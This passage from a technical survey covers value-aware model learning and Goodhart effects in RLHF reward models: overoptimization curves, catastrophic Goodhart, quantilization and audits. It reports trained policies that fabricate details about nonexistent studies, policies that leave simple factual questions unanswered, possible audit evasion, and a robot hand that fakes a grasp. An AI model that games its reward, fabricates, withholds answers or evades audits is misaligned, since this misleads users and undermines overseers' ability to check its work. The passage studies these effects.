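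### Comparisons of the two approaches

Grimm and colleagues compared the losses on two small grid worlds and cartpole, using data from an agent that acted at random and limiting how complex the models could be. Planning with value-equivalent models yielded more reward than planning with models trained on likelihood (in the grid worlds) or squared error (in cartpole). The advantage was largest under the tightest limits.

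The advantage of value-aware losses over maximum likelihood often disappears with larger networks. Wei and colleagues describe tests on two simulated robot tasks in which a value-aware loss called VaGraM converged to solutions similar to those from maximum likelihood when the network was large enough. VaGraM did better when the network had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant variables. A loss based on policy gradients also beat maximum likelihood on a simple linear problem with irrelevant variables, but only matched it on more complex simulated robots. Transition occupancy matching, a weighted likelihood, did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one of the environments tested.

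*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the value-aware losses themselves that may have caused some of the weak results. The agent can't compute E_p[V(s′)] exactly, so it compares the value of one simulated next state with the value of one observed next state. Suppose the true next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. Under the true model, the simulated and observed values differ by 100 half the time, so the average squared difference is 5,000. A model that always predicts a state worth 40 has an average squared difference of only 2,600, so it gets a lower loss than the true model even though the correct average value is 50.

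This happens because the loss includes the variance of the model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several simulated next states and subtract it. In the example, the true model's loss falls to 2,500 and the other model's stays at 2,600, so minimizing the loss selects the true model.

They then compared the corrected loss with a KL-trained model on 1,000 randomly generated finite-state problems, again limiting the complexity of the models. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. This is good evidence for value-aware learning when the model is too simple for its environment. However, the experiment measured how accurately the models evaluated a fixed policy, not whether an agent could use them to find a better one.

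One comparison of value-aware losses used seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved it for the humanoid and made less difference for the dog. The models were also trained to predict the next state's internal representation, using likelihood if the model was probabilistic. Without this second training goal, even a stable value-aware loss achieved almost nothing on the humanoid tasks.

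### The case for one-step likelihood

As with one-shot decisions, no other loss can improve on maximum likelihood in the long run if the model family contains the true dynamics and the data cover the relevant states and actions. Wei and colleagues add that, from a Bayesian point of view, one-step transitions contain all the information an agent needs to learn the model and choose its policy. To use this information optimally, the agent would have to plan with its full uncertainty about the model, which is generally too hard to compute.

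Greater model accuracy may also do little to improve the policy. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Palenicek and colleagues that found diminishing gains in policy performance as models became more accurate. On tasks where even a much more accurate model hardly helps, a different training loss will probably not help much either.

A value-aware model also depends on the policies and value functions used to train it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* that if a model gives the right value function for every deterministic policy, then any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in reality. Many models meet this condition, and they can ignore irrelevant features such as an image's background. But the guarantee fails if training leaves out a single policy and that policy is the only optimal one. One grid world in the 2020 experiments, with 250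 states and three actions, allows about 10¹¹⁹ deterministic policies. In practice, an agent trains on its current policies and value estimates, and those estimates can be badly wrong early in training.

In the three-state example, suppose the reward changes so that the agent earns 1 for landing in state 2 instead of state 1. Action a is still better, since it leads to state 2 with probability 0.4, compared with 0.2 for b. The maximum likelihood model has both probabilities right, so an agent using it would choose a. The model that was value equivalent for the old reward assigns probability 0 to reaching state 2 after action a, so an agent using that model would choose b.

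Several successful systems therefore combine the two kinds of training. TD-MPC, for example, trains its model to predict values, rewards and the internal representation of the next state. Wei and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed Dreamer-v3, whose model is trained largely by likelihood, on a set of 104 control tasks. The two systems also differ in how they plan, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

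## Goodhart effects under strong optimization

In the earlier sections, the decision maker knew the loss or reward and had to learn how the world responds. Often the decision maker also has to measure or learn the objective. A school system may use test scores as a proxy for learning, and a chatbot developer may use a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

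*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, an optimizer that selects for a high proxy also selects for errors in the proxy. In extremal Goodhart, the optimizer reaches a region where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the intervention changes that relationship, as when the protection level changed the sales from which the airline estimated demand. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Regressional and extremal effects need only an imperfect model and an optimizer, so they are the most relevant to acting on a KL-closest model.

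### Selecting errors along with value

Suppose an optimizer compares options whose estimates equal their true worth plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the highest estimate averages 0.85.

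The table extends the example to more options. The last three columns cover the case where true worth also varies across options, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Options | Overestimate if all are equally good | Estimate for the winner if worth varies | True worth of the winner | True worth of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
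| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

When the options vary in true worth, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but so does the winner's true worth, so searching more options still helps. The overestimate is smaller when the options are far apart in worth, because a clearly better option wins despite the noise. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct their simulated figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.

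The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust each estimate by Bayes' rule. If true worth has variance Var(V) around a mean of zero, and the noise has variance Var(X), the expected worth of an option is

estimate × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

In the table, this adjustment halves every estimate. The winner's adjusted estimate is right on average, but the choice stays the same. It can change when some estimates are noisier than others. With Var(V) = 1, an estimate of 4 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1, so the second option is better. The adjustment works only if the variances of V and the noise are right.

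### Searching beyond the fitted region

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because further search can make the result worse. For example, optimizing the straight line fitted to a curved payoff caused no regret when the search stopped at 2 but a regret of 16 when it continued to 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, since the line leaves out a curvature that hardly matters in the observed region. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where even a perfect description of the observed region would fail elsewhere. An example is the shop whose sales collapse once its price passes a rival's. Another of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

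According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional effects tend to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A proxy can therefore pass a test under weak optimization and then fail under stronger optimization because of a different effect. Bayesian shrinkage that corrects for noise does not fix the straight line's error. At x = 10, halving the predicted payoff of 7.5 still leaves it far above the true payoff of −15.

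### Reward models

Developers of language models face both effects when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each response a score r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which

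P(people prefer response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A score difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 implies an 88% chance. The developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, so with enough comparisons the reward model approaches the KL-closest member of its family. The fit is averaged over the pairs that people compared, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model is on unusual responses that were never in a pair.

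The developer then optimizes a language model, called the policy, for a high score. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself, usually to maximize

E[r] − β·KL(policy‖starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The KL divergence used in fitting measures the proxy's accuracy by comparing people's actual choices with those the reward model predicts. The KL penalty instead measures how far the optimizer has moved by comparing the responses of two policies, so it can be small while the proxy is badly wrong about the few responses that have become more common.

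Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the density ratio from the section on leaving the data is at most n. The average error of the scores on the selected responses is therefore at most n times the average error on the starting policy's responses, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of Goodhart effects in reward models. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with its "gold" scores and used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

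The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β now stand for constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, a policy that moves four times as far in KL divergence as the best one loses the entire gain. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000.

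Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart. If the only problem were independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the table above.

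In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the policy's movement sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The curves describe one family of models and a simulated judge, but later sources describe the same general pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the role of data, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the policy's divergence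 as two separate budgets.

### Accuracy and the resulting policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks responses correctly. How well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy depends on how the developer optimizes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tasks when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses.

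When Malik and colleagues instead used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable policy trained by DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with test scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies that scored close to the DPO policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts, led to much worse policies. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results. Part of the contrast with best-of-16 probably comes from the density ratio, which is at most 16 in best-of-16 but has no fixed limit in reinforcement learning.

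The test must also cover the subject on which the policy will be judged. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and rated the policies on tasks about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on a benchmark about those cultures explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while their accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%.

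Even on the same data, two equally accurate proxies can have opposite faults. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies against two proxies that both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Neither proxy could check facts. One gave high scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and the like in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave high scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

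Wang and colleagues used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score leveled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limited how far the policies moved. A plateau is better than the declines found in 2022, but a developer who watched only the proxy would still believe that training was helping.

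### Errors that do no harm

One reason for the weak link between accuracy and results is that some errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest model, training raises the log-weight of a response at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

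Wrongly giving a bad response a low score instead of a very low one is harmless if the score is still below the average, because the response's probability falls anyway. An error on a very improbable response is also harmless at first, because the first factor is tiny.

An error in the proxy can even help training. Suppose the best response is worth 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 0.2, and all the others are worth −1. The average is then −0.62, so the log-weight of the mediocre response rises about 17 times as fast as that of the best one. Training first concentrates on the mediocre response and may stay there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 removes this obstacle. In experiments with a small language model on prompts with two requirements, giving half the reward for meeting one requirement sometimes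 led the model to learn only the easier one.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a harm-aware measure of accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring harmless errors is therefore only a small part of what a good evaluation needs.

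Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses have little effect if the responses' initial probability is below a threshold, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Their proof also assumes scores between −1 and 1. Without a limit on the scores, even a very improbable response can have a large effect.

### When a small KL divergence permits a huge error

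In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true worth and X is the error. They show that whether a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy protects against errors in the proxy depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of an error above t is t⁻², for t of at least 1. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². A new policy that gives these outputs a total probability of α = 0.001, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of about

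α·log(α/10⁻¹²) = 0.001 × 20.7 ≈ 0.02 nats

The policy's average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. If the error is independent of true worth, average true worth does not change. The policy could instead give probability 10⁻⁶ to errors above a billion, which also adds at least 1,000 but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, since the proxy reward can grow without limit while true worth stays at its starting level. The problem is also visible in the formula for the best achievable value of the penalized objective,

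β·log E[exp(U/β)]

where the average is over the starting policy's outputs. This is the same expression as in the rule for decisions under misspecification, with reward in place of loss. For a heavy-tailed U it is infinite, however large β is.

The penalty works better when V and X are both light-tailed and independent. Suppose each is normal with variance 1. The optimal policy weights every output by exp(U/β), which raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each and produces a divergence of 1/β² nats. With β = 0.5, true worth and the error each rise by 2, at a divergence of 4 nats. Half of the gain in U is true worth at any β, and a weaker penalty always gives more true worth. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that true worth grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if V has no upper bound.

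Real errors are rarely independent of true worth. For instance, a response can score well because it is long, even though its length makes it worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that several natural ways of weakening the independence assumption make the result false. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. This is because an error of 1 multiplies an output's weight by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

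Scores from current reward models do not appear to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a language model looked roughly normally distributed. When they searched for texts with extreme scores, the best one scored about 1.9 above average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search did not cover every possible text, so more extreme scores may exist. The analysis shows that catastrophic policies exist, but whether training produces one depends on the algorithm.

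A developer can prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward. With a cap of 10, moving 0.001 of the probability adds at most about 0.01 to the expected reward. But a cap distorts the objective if real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones.

### Bayesian uncertainty about the objective

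An agent could spread its belief over many possible objectives and maximize their average instead of optimizing a single proxy. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent that properly accounts for all its uncertainty this way would have no Goodhart problem. Abram Demski disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

He first argues that a weighted average of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. It may withstand more optimization, but there is no obvious reason it should withstand an unlimited amount. Bayes' rule removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is right, or at least includes a true hypothesis. Without a true hypothesis, beliefs may never settle, as in the coin example in the first section.

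Demski then argues that including the true objective may not be enough. Suppose every objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An action that scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on all the others has a weighted average of 0.6, so it beats an action that scores 1 on the true objective and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4. Only a weight above one half rules this out, and even a weight of 0.6 guarantees the true objective only a third of its maximum. If the weights were accurate probabilities, sacrificing the objective with a weight of 0.4 would be a reasonable gamble. Demski worries that they are rough numbers in a computer program, and that a strong optimizer will search for actions that satisfy many wrong objectives together.

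In a reply below the article, Armstrong agreed that the set must contain the true objective. But he defines that objective as the result of a process that constructs it from human preferences, so a large enough set contains it by definition. He also argued that the agent need not foresee every future problem, as long as its objective would let it recognize a problem when it arose.

His third point was that the threshold of one half depends on value being roughly proportional to resources. Suppose two objectives with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 compete for one unit of resources. If value is proportional to resources, the best division gives everything to the second objective. If value is the square root of resources, the best division gives the first objective about 16% of the resources, which yields about 39% of its maximum value. An objective is therefore hard to sacrifice completely if its value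 falls steeply as its resources approach zero.

Demski accepted that more assumptions could improve the guarantee. For example, plausible objectives learned from the same data should agree on many things, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while doing very badly on one. He still preferred methods that do not require a true hypothesis, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. Armstrong's third point is the strongest because it shows that the shape of the objectives matters as well as their weights. His first point moves the difficulty into the construction process, which someone still has to get right.

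Combining several reward models is a practical version of the same idea, but it fails if the models share an error. Wang and colleagues scored each response by the lower of the scores from two proxy reward models from different model families. Judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to the starting policy's 61% of the time, compared with 67% after training on one proxy. Neither proxy could verify facts, so using both did not add that ability.

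### Fitting the proxy for the decision

Decision-aware fitting can correct misplaced accuracy here, as it did for the shop. If people have compared many responses like those the policy will produce, the developer can give more weight to errors that would change the policy, or choose between reward models using a measure that accounts for harm.

Training with the SPO loss cannot make up for missing coverage, because the loss requires the actual costs of the alternatives in each past case. The equivalent for a reward model is the true quality of the responses that the optimized policy will give, which the developer does not know before training. A developer who penalizes a known fault may only replace it with another. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for length, responses became shorter, but the rate at which judges preferred them fell to 60%.

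Decision-aware fitting also takes the loss as given. If people prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model chosen for its effect on human approval will lead to confident answers more efficiently.

### Quantilization

Another approach is to optimize less. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts on average. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from that fraction. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula, which divides the base probability of each action above the cutoff by q and splits the remaining probability among actions tied at the cutoff.

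No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it with probability at most one in 10,000. More generally, if every action causes some nonnegative amount of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution, even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful.

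This limit is much safer than a KL penalty in the heavy-tailed example. If errors dominate the proxy, the top 1% of outputs have errors above 10, averaging 20. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The catastrophic policy's divergence is only 0.02 nats, but its average error is more than 50 times the quantilizer's. It makes some outputs a billion times as likely, which adds little to the KL divergence because their total probability remains small.

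Quantilization protects less well against errors on common outputs than on rare ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a small exact model where the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, stronger selection first raises true reward to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. A method that can change the policy only within a narrow limit ends at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, even the limited method lowers true reward to 0.04, while the proxy reward is 0.87.

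Quantilization also needs a trusted base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. It could come from imitating people, but an imitation that is good on average may still be wrong about rare actions. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten steps in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole sequences avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over sequences.

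Weaker optimization also gives up good actions along with bad ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that weakening optimization uniformly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. It is more favorable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, which removes the incentive for some elaborate strategies without reducing short-term performance. The case for quantilization is strongest when a single disaster would outweigh many small gains and the designer has good reason to trust the base distribution.

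### Fresh judgments

The developer can also collect new comparisons of the optimized policy's responses, refit the reward model and continue optimizing. This addresses coverage directly, because the new data come from the region the optimizer has reached. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. Splitting a run of length d into k rounds then adds β·d·log k to the gold score. If a single round would peak at d, two rounds raise the gain by 69% over a single round, three by 110% and four by 139%, so each additional round adds less. The part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise does not shrink.

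Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) show a similar pattern. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after about three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust procedure, but it was somewhat less flexible.

Larger datasets also reduce the share of the proxy gain that has no matching gold gain. When Wang and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling, this share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

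They also tested audits, in which a random share of training responses received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated them by too much. They made the fine larger when audits were rarer, keeping the audit probability times the fine constant. Auditing 2% of responses barely improved on no audits (the preference rate was 67% in both cases), while auditing 20% raised the rate to 71%. Rare, large fines made training erratic because a few responses dominated each update.

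Auditing only the responses on which two proxies strongly disagreed did slightly better, at 73%, with far fewer audits than the 20% condition. But slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may be an early sign that training can produce responses that avoid audits when the rule is predictable. This evidence is weak because the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

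Fresh judgments can correct the proxy only if they are right. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out the gap between what people approve and what they want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from the same people watching the same kind of video would only have reinforced the mistake. To correct it, the evaluators would have needed a different view of the hand or some other way to check whether it was holding the ball.
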